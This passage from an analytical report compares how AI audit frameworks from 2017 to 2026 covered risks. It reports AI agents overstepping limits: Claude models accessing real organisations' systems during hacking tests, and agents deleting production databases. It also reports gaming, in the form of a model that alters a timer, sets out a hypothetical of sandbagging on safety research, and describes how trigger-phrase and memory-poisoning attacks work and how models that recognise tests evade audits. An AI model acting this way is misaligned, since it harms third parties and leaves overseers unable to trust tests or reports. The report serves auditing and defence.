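Anthropic made a more serious disclosure on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company added a fourth case in an assessment on 9 September. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software.

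Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traced all four cases to that mistake by an outside company that helped run the tests. But the models also came across evidence that the systems were real and discounted it. Anthropic judged their conduct reckless, though it found no attempt to hide anything.

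This closely resembles the example of the cleaning robot and its vase. The models had a target to reach, and other people's computers were in the way. An investigator could have found the right name for this in Siva Kumar and colleagues, but KPMG again had the useful control, which was to limit access to the intended task. The testers believed they had done this by cutting off the internet. An access review that only compared the settings with the plan might have missed the mistake. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment takes about a minute, and doing so before every run would probably have prevented all four incidents.

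The other bot controls would have helped less. A rule against attacking real systems works only if the model recognises that a system is real, and these models had been given a reason to think none were. The stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Anthropic found the first three cases only later, when it reviewed transcripts of past tests.

That review also shows how much work it takes to use logs as a control. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had AI agents search 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agents initially missed the fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. Reading just the smaller set at one transcript a minute would take a person 2,350 hours, well over a year of full-time work. In practice, only another AI system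 can read logs on this scale, and somebody has to check how much it misses.

Anthropic also brought in METR to investigate independently. Under the initial eight-week agreement, Anthropic gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. An internal auditor in 2018 would have recognised the reason for an independent review, which is that the people who ran the tests are badly placed to judge them.

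### Poor work that looks like honest failure

Developers can train models to respect such limits better. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. In its safety overview, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

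A model that stays within every limit could still do poor work on purpose. Suppose a developer gives a model coding tasks and describes some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The work is equally hard under both descriptions, but the model completes 10% of the graded items in the first group and 16% in the second, without mentioning that it is holding back.

None of KPMG's bot controls would catch this. The model uses its own account, opens only files it is allowed to open and does nothing that an access setting could block. An emergency stop would not help, because the fault is that the model does too little. The IIA's procedure of comparing intended and actual results comes closer to catching it, but the auditor would need to know what the model could have achieved. In this example the model fails on most items under either description, so one more failure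 would not look suspicious.

The developer could expose the gap by changing only the stated purpose of each task, much as researchers swap the names on identical CVs to test for bias, but it would need a lot of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of graded items under each description is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490

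This treats the items as independent. Items from the same task usually succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher. An auditor who looked at 20 pieces of work would have almost no chance of seeing the pattern.

An open refusal would be far easier to audit than quiet underperformance, because it appears in the log and someone can decide whether to overrule it.

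## What could have been known by the end of 2019?

On eight of the yardstick's 15 rows, none of the six frameworks scored above 1. On a ninth, departure from intent, only the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue reached 2. Researchers or journalists had written about nearly all of these nine risks before 2020, and had explained how the harm would happen or reported a real case for most of them. Attacks by plain instruction are the main exception.

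A framework can fairly be blamed only for missing something that was public when it was written. KPMG was already presenting its matrix in November 2017, and the IIA's series ended in February 2018. ISACA's white paper cites an article from May 2018, so it was finished at least a few months after the IIA's series. The other three frameworks appeared in 2019, from April onwards.

### What specialists had published

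The best account of systems that pursue the wrong thing was available to all six. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five kinds of accident, using an office cleaning robot as its example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera, and one that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. The catalogue's story of the box and the vase comes word for word from this paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) puts the research behind the five problems at 170 papers, so the 2016 paper summarised a field rather than one group's concerns.

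Amodei and colleagues also proposed remedies and described their weaknesses. One was to keep a robot out of situations where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. KPMG's limits on a bot's access follow the same principle. The researchers also considered measuring a system's influence by how precisely its choices control its surroundings, but saw that this would fail. A system with a button that cuts the power to a million homes would score very low, because the button offers only two choices. An auditor could have understood the danger from the paper but would not have found a finished control in it.

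There were real cases too. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes some from a public list kept by the researcher Victoria Krakovna. An automatic debugging program, reported in 2013, was supposed to make a faulty program's output match a stored file of correct answers, but it deleted the file. Similarly, when o3 was asked in 2025 to make a program faster, it altered a timer.

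The main source on deliberate misuse was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers published in the same month the IIA finished its series. It covered roughly the next five years and explained why AI would help attackers. A phishing email written for one person works better than a mass mailing, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. Suppose one tailored email in 200 succeeds and brings in $2,000, an average of $10 per email sent. Few criminals will do an hour of skilled work for that, but if software can write each email for a few cents, it becomes worth sending them to almost everyone.

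Brundage and colleagues noted that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. They also expected imitated voices, automated searches for software weaknesses, and disinformation campaigns aimed at particular groups. These warnings were specific enough for a company to act on. In 2018, for example, a finance department could have stopped treating good grammar or a familiar voice as evidence that a payment request was genuine.

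Companies had also seen a chatbot go wrong in public. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016), in the business magazine Fortune, reported that Microsoft's head of research had apologised for the chatbot Tay's posts two days after its launch. The apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a weakness the company had overlooked. It offered no general method for preventing a repeat, but the case gave any company with a public chatbot a reason to test it against people trying to make it misbehave.

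### GPT-2 and the trigger phrases

GPT-2 was the first widely reported sign that one model might do many jobs. OpenAI stated the idea in the title of its February 2019 technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model wrote a summary, although nobody had trained it specifically to summarise. By the usual measure, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, so a reader in 2019 could reasonably have thought the model interesting but of no use to a bank.

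OpenAI was more worried about misuse. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the company withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 at first because of concerns about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says it hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Newspapers covered the decision widely, so a framework writer could have learned of these concerns without reading any research.

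In August 2019 came an experiment much closer to prompt injection than anything in the six frameworks. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short phrases that would push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they were attached to. The search worked roughly like this:

1. Put a dull starting phrase, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of ordinary texts.
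2. Measure the model's loss, a number that falls as the chosen wrong answer becomes more likely.
3. For each word in the phrase, estimate which replacement would reduce the loss most.
4. Swap in the best candidates and repeat until the phrase stops improving.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. If e is the list for the current word, e′ the list for a possible replacement and g the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in those numbers, then

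estimated change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This lets a computer compare the whole vocabulary without running the model once for every word. The resulting phrases were mostly nonsense, but putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another phrase made GPT-2 produce racist text, even when the user's words had nothing to do with race.

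Wallace and colleagues needed access to a model's internal numbers to find a trigger phrase, but the phrases often worked on other models. One built for the smallest GPT-2 also worked on the next size up. They pointed out that an attacker could alter a web page so that a system reading it would give malicious answers. Prompt injections are delivered the same way, as Greshake and colleagues demonstrated with instructions three and a half years later. Unlike a prompt injection, which tells the model what to do, a trigger phrase exploits a quirk in the model's numbers.

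### Which misses were avoidable?

The table sorts the missed risks by what had been published about them by the end of 2019. "Specific" means someone had described the mechanism or reported a real case in enough detail for a framework to use. "Speculative" means someone had raised the possibility, but the harm depended on better systems or on a step nobody had demonstrated. Instruction attacks have two rows because the evidence for their two parts differs.

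| Missed risk | Best evidence before 2020 | Public from | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from intent | Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Specific |
| Dangerous or hateful content | Tay | March 2016 | Specific |
| Abusive sexual images | Press reports on face-swapped pornography | December 2017 | Specific |
| Help for attackers | Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | Specific |
| Information integrity | Brundage and colleagues; GPT-2 | February 2018 | Specific |
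| Environmental impact | Estimates of the energy used to train language models | June 2019 | Specific |
| Weapons knowledge | A general warning that AI would give unskilled people skilled methods of attack | February 2018 | Speculative |
| Confabulation | Invented content in machine translation; GPT-2's samples | 2018 | Speculative |
| Hostile text in material a model reads | Wallace and colleagues | August 2019 | Speculative |
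| Jailbreaks and injected instructions in plain language | None known | 2022 | Not yet published |

Departure from intent is the clearest avoidable omission, because an explanation of it had been available for more than a year when the first framework appeared. Help for attackers is the next clearest, but only for ISACA, McKinsey and PwC, which had time to include it. The IIA and KPMG had largely finished their work by February 2018. After Tay, anyone advising on chatbots could have included the risk of hateful content, but Tay was not evidence of the risks in private conversations about self-harm, which companies now have to consider.

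Two of the specific risks, deepfakes and the energy used in training, were public but had little to do with most readers' work, so leaving out either was a defensible choice of scope. In 2019 the research company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic. The danger was already real, but a bank with a fraud detector had no product that could make such a video. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published their estimates of training energy in June 2019, too late for four of the six frameworks, and a bank's loan-scoring formula used a trivial amount of energy.

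The speculative risks are harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues warned about unskilled attackers, but their example was self-aiming rifles, not a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus. Researchers were already using the word "hallucination" for translations with no basis in the original text. One of GPT-2's first published samples was a news story about unicorns in the Andes that quoted a nonexistent scientist. OpenAI presented it as an example of fluent writing. Confabulation became a risk to companies only when people began to ask such models for facts. A stricter reader could still call it specific, because the essential behaviour was already visible.

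Nobody deserves blame for failing to anticipate plain-language attacks by the end of 2019. Jailbreaking requires a model trained to refuse some requests, and prompt injection requires a model that reliably follows instructions. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests and did not reliably follow instructions.

This sorting probably makes foresight look easier than it was, because forerunners are easy to find once you know what to search for. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers in two years on deliberate attacks against machine learning alone, and nothing at the time showed that the one on trigger phrases would be the most important in 2026. It is fairer to criticise the frameworks for missing the risks described in Amodei and colleagues' paper and Brundage and colleagues' report, because both summarised whole fields for outsiders.

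### Did other writers leave out the same things?

Two reviews from the period help show whether these gaps were limited to corporate frameworks. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents on ethical AI and found eleven recurring principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines. It was published in February 2020, but a 2019 preprint had already covered 21 of them with nearly the same results.

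| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, of 84 | Hagendorff, of 22 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) |
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 17 (77%) |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 60 (71%) | 16 (73%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) |
| Dual use, military AI and arms races | no separate count | 8 (36%) |
| Sustainability; hidden social and environmental costs | 14 (17%) | 2 (9%) |
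| Artificial general intelligence | no separate count | 0 |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because the reviewers drew their categories differently. "Sustainability" in the larger review includes peace and fairer societies, and Jobin and colleagues cite only one document on making AI use less energy. Both reviews also count a subject whether or not a document explains it, so a tick means about the same as a score of 1.

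Even so, the reviews show a pattern much like that of the six frameworks. Fairness appears in about four-fifths of the documents in each review and privacy in more than half, while energy use is rare. All five of the frameworks scored on environmental impact got 0, which could easily have happened by chance. If five documents each had a 17% chance of mentioning sustainability, there would be about a 40% chance (0.83⁵) that none did.

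Hagendorff also found that hardly any guideline discussed automated propaganda, fake news, deepfakes or election fraud, and saw no good excuse for the omission. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mostly used "harm" to mean discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Both reviews include the report by Brundage and colleagues, and without it the documents they reviewed would cover misuse even less.

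The corporate frameworks did better on some practical matters. KPMG and McKinsey both explained how over-reliance on AI could cause trouble, while only one guideline in the larger review explicitly warned against it. Five of the six frameworks covered suppliers reasonably well, but none of the eleven principles concerns them. The auditors and consultants knew more than the people writing about ethics did about how companies buy and run software, though they had a narrower view of who might suffer.

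### What the specialists got wrong

A company that had followed the specialists closely would have learned the right mechanisms, but some of the dates would have been wrong. Brundage and colleagues summarised a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Most respondents thought it more likely than not that AI would match people at every task surveyed within fifty years. The median estimates were that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The translation estimate was about right, but the essay estimate was about three years late, since GPT-4 could write a good school essay in 2023.

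Warnings about misuse, by contrast, tended to be early. By November 2019, OpenAI had found only "minimal evidence" that anyone was misusing GPT-2, which helped persuade it to publish the largest version. The simplest explanation is that the model wrote too badly to be much use to a propagandist, though the slow release may instead have given people time to prepare. The kinds of misuse OpenAI feared came later, with much stronger models. Brundage and colleagues had said that their scenarios were not firm forecasts, but several of the attacks they considered plausible within five years were likewise still uncommon in early 2023 and became routine later.

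A less noticed mistake was to underestimate the harm that systems can do just by giving advice. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which simply make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually had "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with machines that run industrial processes. They were right about the speech software of the time, but a chatbot can cause harm with words alone when it invents a court case or talks to a suicidal teenager. A company that relied on this distinction would have neglected the risks from its chatbots.

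Safety research also had gaps. Manheim complained that researchers had concentrated on single systems and paid little attention to what happens when several interact, even though companies were already running such systems in shared markets.

Hagendorff's treatment of general intelligence shows how uncertain opinion was. In the preprint, he found it striking that no guideline discussed the subject, but added that real experts generally regarded strong AI as "rather absurd". That was hard to reconcile with the survey. He kept the remark in the published version but also acknowledged that significant parts of the AI community thought general intelligence likely. An auditor who asked two specialists in 2019 could easily have received incompatible answers, and might reasonably have decided to concentrate on existing systems such as loan models.

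### Why did the frameworks miss what was in print?

The explanation that the texts support most clearly is that auditors need agreed criteria. ISACA complained in 2018 that AI had no mature auditing framework, no specific regulations and almost no widely accepted precedents. An auditor can't easily mark a company down for breaking a standard that doesn't exist. But this explains a shortage of controls better than a shortage of warnings, because the IIA listed the risk that customers would reject AI even though there was no standard for that either.

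There is also good evidence that the frameworks drew on existing knowledge of IT. KPMG and ISACA both built on COBIT. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed the same habit when they tested their catalogue on software developers and lawyers, who often treated a machine learning failure as a familiar kind of attack, such as data theft. Putting a new risk in an old category makes it easier to classify but harder to recognize as new. But PwC and McKinsey missed most of the same risks without building on COBIT.

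Clients probably asked the consultants only about products they already had, but this is conjecture because none of the frameworks records their questions. KPMG's group did start from AI projects in its members' own companies. McKinsey Quarterly limited its article to direct consequences of developing or misapplying AI, which may reflect what executives wanted to read or merely the length of an article. The article did recognise that executives were complacent, and imagined one saying that the company had no AI that could "blow up", such as a self-driving car.

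The idea that the authors counted only harm to the firm fits the IIA's list but not McKinsey's, which also covers individuals and society. Even so, McKinsey's article ends with a warning about the company, which could face an "existential crisis that could bring the organization to its knees". More importantly, this idea can't explain the failure to mention AI-assisted phishing. Companies are victims of phishing, so an author who cared only about the firm should have put it near the top of the list.

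The remaining possibility is that few of the authors followed safety research. ISACA knew that there was plenty of research on AI but described it as highly technical and not usually aimed at traditional auditors. Its reading list includes consultancy reports, magazine articles and *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark's popular book on the long-term future of AI, but neither Amodei and colleagues' paper nor Brundage and colleagues' report. KPMG mentioned *Superintelligence* but set it aside. Both groups had therefore come across the argument about machines that outthink humanity, but apparently not the work on more practical problems, such as a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up.

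Siva Kumar and colleagues are the exception that supports this explanation. They cited Amodei and colleagues, quoted the vase example in full, and produced the only framework to explain why a system might not do what its makers wanted. One document is weak evidence, and the group was unusual in other ways, since two of the five worked at Microsoft, which builds machine-learning systems. Reading the research did not help them anticipate AI-assisted crime, because they had chosen to cover only failures of machine learning itself.

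The ethics guidelines give a reason to doubt that anything specific to auditing was the main cause of these omissions. Most of their writers had no audit criteria to satisfy, no COBIT and no consulting clients, yet many also left out propaganda and energy use. Hagendorff noticed that the guidelines most often mentioned subjects, such as privacy and fairness, for which engineers already had technical fixes or could imagine them. The same may be true of the corporate frameworks. That would explain why biased data, which a company can measure and correct, appears in so many more of them than criminal use of better writing tools. No one has tested this, and engineers may instead have built tools for whatever the guidelines kept mentioning.

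## Have later frameworks closed the gaps?

Later frameworks have closed some of the gaps, mostly by naming risks the early ones left out. KPMG and NIST now cover confabulation and prompt injection, but the IIA's updated audit framework mentions neither. The newest guidance on agents is more practical, partly because it revives controls KPMG proposed for bots in 2018. Neither KPMG's list of risk categories nor the IIA's framework covers models that can detect when they are being tested.

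### KPMG's new guide

KPMG's British firm, which published the 2018 matrix, brought out a successor in March 2026. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026) has 18 categories of risk under ten qualities that AI should have, such as fairness, safety and reliability. Four of the new categories cover subjects that none of the 17 headings of 2018 mentioned:

- **Unsafe prompt engineering:** what people ask a model to do may leak confidential data, create malicious code, help with social engineering or cause an outage.
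- **Distinguishing human and AI content:** people who can't tell the two apart may be misinformed or stop trusting the source.
- **Threat to humans:** someone may use AI against human life and well-being.
- **Sustainability:** AI consumes energy and produces electronic waste.

The entry on prompts is the most useful, because it could have alerted a manager to a leak like Samsung's. But it treats the prompt as the source of danger, and in a prompt injection the user's own prompt is usually harmless. "Threat to humans" is about as vague as PwC's 2019 paragraph on physical harm.

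KPMG's British guide, *Deploying trustworthy AI*, lists no controls. The American firm published a longer guide of the same name in 2025, which lists controls and covers hallucinations and both direct and indirect prompt injection. Both firms call the guide the first of its kind, which is an odd claim in Britain because KPMG had published 78 AI risks and 106 controls there eight years earlier.

KPMG recommends defending against prompt injection with software that detects suspicious activity. An auditor can test the software by sending the system a known attack and checking for an alarm. Such software is a weaker defence against attackers who adapt, as EchoLeak showed by getting past Microsoft's filter.

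For hallucinations, KPMG suggests checking outputs continuously and putting a disclaimer at the top of each one. The checks are sensible, though KPMG doesn't explain what a company should compare the outputs with. The disclaimer is easy to audit but probably does little, since many consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment accepted GPT-4's wrong answer even after training.

In KPMG's example of performance monitoring, the owner reviews a sample of outputs every quarter, resolves any discrepancy above a set limit within five business days, and withdraws the system immediately if the problem is major. This process would suit the bank's loan-scoring model, which gets worse slowly, but not an agent that can erase a database. KPMG had given the reason in 2018, when it warned that controls must operate as fast as the risk develops.

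In 2018 KPMG devoted 13 controls to accounts and access, but none of the 18 categories in the British guide concerns either. KPMG hasn't necessarily abandoned those controls, because it tells readers to use the guide alongside their existing frameworks for security, privacy and suppliers. It also mentions access controls among the things to consider. A company that follows this advice may be well protected. The danger is that the AI team leaves access to the security team, which gives an agent the same access as the employee it works for.

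### The IIA's second attempt

The IIA reviewed its framework in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. The review concluded that the framework "remains largely relevant and useful" in most areas of internal audit. It warned of data breaches, copyright infringement in AI-written content, and attackers who tamper with a language model's training data. It did not mention that language models can invent facts, although a New York court had fined lawyers two months earlier for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

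The best ideas in the review came from Eric Wilson, who runs internal audit at an American energy company. At a previous employer, he worked on a system that combined bots, data science and AI and was supposed to improve itself. The team wrote controls for each part, then realised that it also needed limits on how far the AI could change the other parts. Wilson also asks companies about "efficiency boundaries", the points at which they stop a system from becoming more efficient because they would no longer understand what it was doing. Both ideas are relevant to the risk that a system will depart from what its owners intended, on which the original framework scored 0.

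Neither idea appears in the updated framework. The IIA released it in December 2023, according to The IIA's *IIA Launches an AI Knowledge Center*, and a further edition followed in September 2024. On its website, the IIA advertises expanded coverage of generative AI and large language models. In the IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese translation, that coverage mostly explains what such models are and gives examples. The scoring rules used for the old framework give the new one the same total:

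| Row | IIA, 2017–18 | IIA, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Environmental impact | 0 | 1 |
| Bias and homogenisation | 2 | 2 |
| Human reliance on AI | 1 | 0 |
| Information integrity | 1 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 0 | 1 |
| Suppliers and components | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful autonomous action | 1 | 0 |
| The other seven rows | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 45** | **9** | **9** |

Recall is also unchanged, at 40% for a score of 1 and 13% for a score of 2. The exact tie is partly luck, since a more generous scorer could give the new edition a point for human reliance because its instructions to auditors include finding out how the organisation examines AI outputs. But it is hard to read the new edition as showing much more foresight, even though the IIA's staff could by then look up what had gone wrong.

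The IIA now lists environmental harm and copyright among nine possible consequences, but explains neither. It also kept its four types of machine from 2017, and puts ChatGPT in the "limited memory" type, which in 2017 included the self-driving car. The IIA has at least become more cautious about two of the other types. It had expected research to produce practical uses for machines with a "theory of mind", but now describes them as theoretical.

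The new edition is better as a guide to ordinary audit work. It recommends an inventory of AI uses, a formal process for approving new ones and a policy on acceptable use, all of which would help a company find out what its employees are pasting into chatbots. It also has a practical procedure for opaque models from suppliers, in which the auditor records what the supplier has not disclosed, such as the training data, and keeps the board informed of any consequences so that the company can decide whether to change supplier. Unlike an audit of the developer's records, this doesn't require the supplier's cooperation.

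The IIA has since added material around the framework. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes questionnaires for managers, risk staff, audit committees and boards, and an August 2026 guide to prompts. That guide, the IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, mentions that auditors who use a model in their own work, such as writing reports, need to check its outputs for hallucinations. The framework they use to audit other people's models still doesn't mention hallucinations.

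### ISACA's separate pieces

ISACA has largely kept to its 2018 view that auditors can adapt what they already have. In 2024 it still saw no single standard method for auditing AI, and offered a library of controls drawn from other frameworks. In May 2025 it published a white paper on governing AI systems with COBIT. The fifth edition of its general IT audit framework, announced in February 2026, adds guidance on AI and machine learning. COSO, which publishes a widely used American framework for internal control, has similarly adapted it to generative AI (IIA, 2026).

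ISACA's journal has addressed agents more directly. In May, *Future-Ready* (Koriat, 2026) proposed a framework for governing them. In July, *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) described the controls that companies with agents probably already have: human approval before important actions, logs of what the agent did, and access based on the agent's role. KPMG's earlier advice on bots also included role-based access.

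In April 2026, an agent deleted the entire production database of a company called PocketOS, nine months after the similar accident with Replit's agent. Pironti (2026) discussed the deletion in *Practitioner's Corner* that September and blamed the danger on giving agents privileged access.

### NIST and ISO

The general standards came out just as language models were spreading. NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists security risks much like those in the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue, including altered inputs, poisoned data and stolen models, but does not mention prompt injection.

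An appendix to the NIST framework did identify the underlying problem. NIST warned that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict because the models have "emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody designed. It also recommended having a way to switch off any system whose results don't fit its intended use. This was good general advice, but a company would have had to work out for itself what it implied for a chatbot.

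NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which supplied twelve rows of the yardstick, is far more specific. It lists more than 200 suggested actions, with a set for each risk. The actions for confabulation include checking the sources and citations in a model's output.

Revisions can also reduce a framework's coverage. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The first two correspond to rows on the yardstick, and the third is closely related to the row on bias.

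ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how a company organises its management of AI. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and the assessment of a system's effects on people. One control requires the company to use AI systems in line with their intended use, so this standard also keeps the central idea of the early frameworks.

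The standard also lists sources of risk, including a system's level of automation and a lack of transparency, but it doesn't list confabulation or prompt injection. ISO expects each company to identify its own risks and choose controls to match, which keeps the standard from going out of date quickly. However, two companies with the same certificate can be prepared for very different dangers. For example, one may have tested its assistant against hostile emails while the other has never considered them.

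### Guidance on agents

The most detailed lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose volunteers publish rankings of software weaknesses. Its first list for language models, from August 2023, put prompt injection at the top. It also included "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, such as letting an assistant send email when it only needs to read it.

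OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its ten entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. The last entry is "rogue agents", a phrase very close to the one on PwC's undated web page, but OWASP, unlike PwC, explains how it could happen. In one of its examples, an agent assigned to cut cloud costs finds that deleting the backups is the most effective way to do it. This is the same problem as the robot and the vase, but the example is specific enough for an IT manager to see which permission to remove.

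The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is closer to what an auditor would use. It calls on organisations to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and prepare the people who will use it. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse. It also warns that people who approve too many requests may stop checking them properly. KPMG's 2018 framework also included separate identities and access limits, but it did not need this warning because its bots did not request approval for their actions.

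In April 2025, Microsoft's red team updated the 2019 work of Siva Kumar and colleagues with a catalogue of failures in AI agents. Unlike the earlier version, it includes remedies. The team also tested one attack on an email assistant that could store memories. It sent the assistant an email with instructions to remember to forward certain messages to the attacker. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% after the team made an ordinary improvement to the assistant by telling it to check its memory before replying to emails.

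The Microsoft catalogue also lists "organizational knowledge loss", which occurs when a company hands so much work to agents that its own staff can no longer do it. KPMG warned about the same problem in 2018, but its 2026 guide has no separate category for it.

### How long did the new entries take?

The delay between a risk's first public demonstration and its first appearance in a framework depends on the starting date chosen. For prompt injection, Riley Goodside's examples in September 2022 are a natural choice. For confabulation, the table starts in November 2022, when Meta withdrew its scientific language model Galactica three days after its release because it wrote convincing nonsense and invented references. Starting with GPT-2's story about unicorns would add 45 months to the delay.

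The table's first case of harmful autonomous action is from September 2024. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent built on Claude to connect to a desktop computer. The agent connected, then upgraded the computer's software without being asked and left it unable to start. There may be earlier cases, but this one involved a general-purpose model, real damage and a step that nobody had approved.

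| Publisher | Confabulation (from November 2022) | Prompt injection (from September 2022) | Harmful autonomous action (from September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | August 2023: 9 months | August 2023: 11 months | August 2023: 13 months early |
| NIST | July 2024: 20 months | July 2024: 22 months | August 2025, in a proposal: 11 months |
| KPMG | 2025: 26 to 37 months | 2025: 28 to 39 months | 2018, for bots: about six years early |
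| IIA | Not in the September 2024 edition: over 22 months | Not in the September 2024 edition: over 24 months | February 2018, for robots: 79 months early |

KPMG's delays are ranges because its 2025 guide gives no month. The figures apply to its guides to risks and controls, and the firm may have warned clients sooner in other ways. NIST's entry for agents is a plan to adapt its general security controls to them. ISACA is missing because it spreads its advice over a toolkit, white papers, courses and a journal, so it has no single framework whose first entry can be dated.

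OWASP was the quickest to cover both risks that arose from language models. Its lists are short, and security specialists write them for other security specialists. KPMG built its guide around the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act, so it had to wait for those documents. A company that relied only on an accounting firm or an audit institute would therefore have learned of prompt injection at least a year later than one that read OWASP's list.

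The last column looks very different because KPMG and the IIA wrote about machines that act years before language models could act. Both then shifted their focus to models that generate text. The IIA's 2024 edition discusses robots only as useful tools, and KPMG's public list of categories in 2026 has no entry for agents.

### Do the current frameworks cover known failures?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan and colleagues, February 2025) tried to measure the remaining gaps in three documents: NIST's 2023 framework, a toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, and the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI. It identified 136 security concerns, graded them by severity and likelihood, and examined how far each document resolved them. By its count, NIST's framework left 69% of its identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns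 unresolved.

These percentages are less alarming than they look. The researchers based their concerns on reading the documents, not on recorded incidents, and NIST kept its framework general on purpose. The audit also left out the more specific 2024 profile. The audit still supports the narrower conclusion that a company can follow a general framework faithfully and have to design most of its security controls itself.

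Another way to test the frameworks is to take actual failures and check whether a relevant control had already been published.

| Failure | Date | Earlier published control |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | OWASP, August 2023: separate outside material from instructions and limit the model's access |
| Replit's agent erases a live database | July 2025 | OWASP, August 2023: limit permissions and require human approval |
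| Deloitte's report cites invented sources | 2025 | NIST, July 2024: check sources and citations |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | Singapore, January 2026: limit access and require approval for irreversible steps |

In all four cases, somebody had published a suitable control before the failure. Four well-known cases are not a representative sample, and it is easier to match a control to a failure afterwards than to pick it out of 200 suggested actions beforehand. Even so, the cases suggest that a lack of written controls was no longer the problem for these risks. Deloitte's staff, for example, could easily have found NIST's recommendation.

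### Models that recognise tests

All the frameworks, old and new, rely on testing. A loan-scoring formula gives an auditor and a loan officer the same result, so testing it shows how it behaves in use. This is not certain for a language model, which may respond differently if it detects signs that the situation is artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, published in May 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

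Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. If it does, the effect on an audit can be large. Suppose a model does something harmful in a proportion q of real cases, recognises a proportion r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The rate an auditor sees is then

q × (1 − r)

With q = 2% and r = 80%, the auditor sees a rate of 0.4%. The airline would need about 750 runs instead of 149 to be as likely to catch the error in its chatbot's refund reply. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the error.

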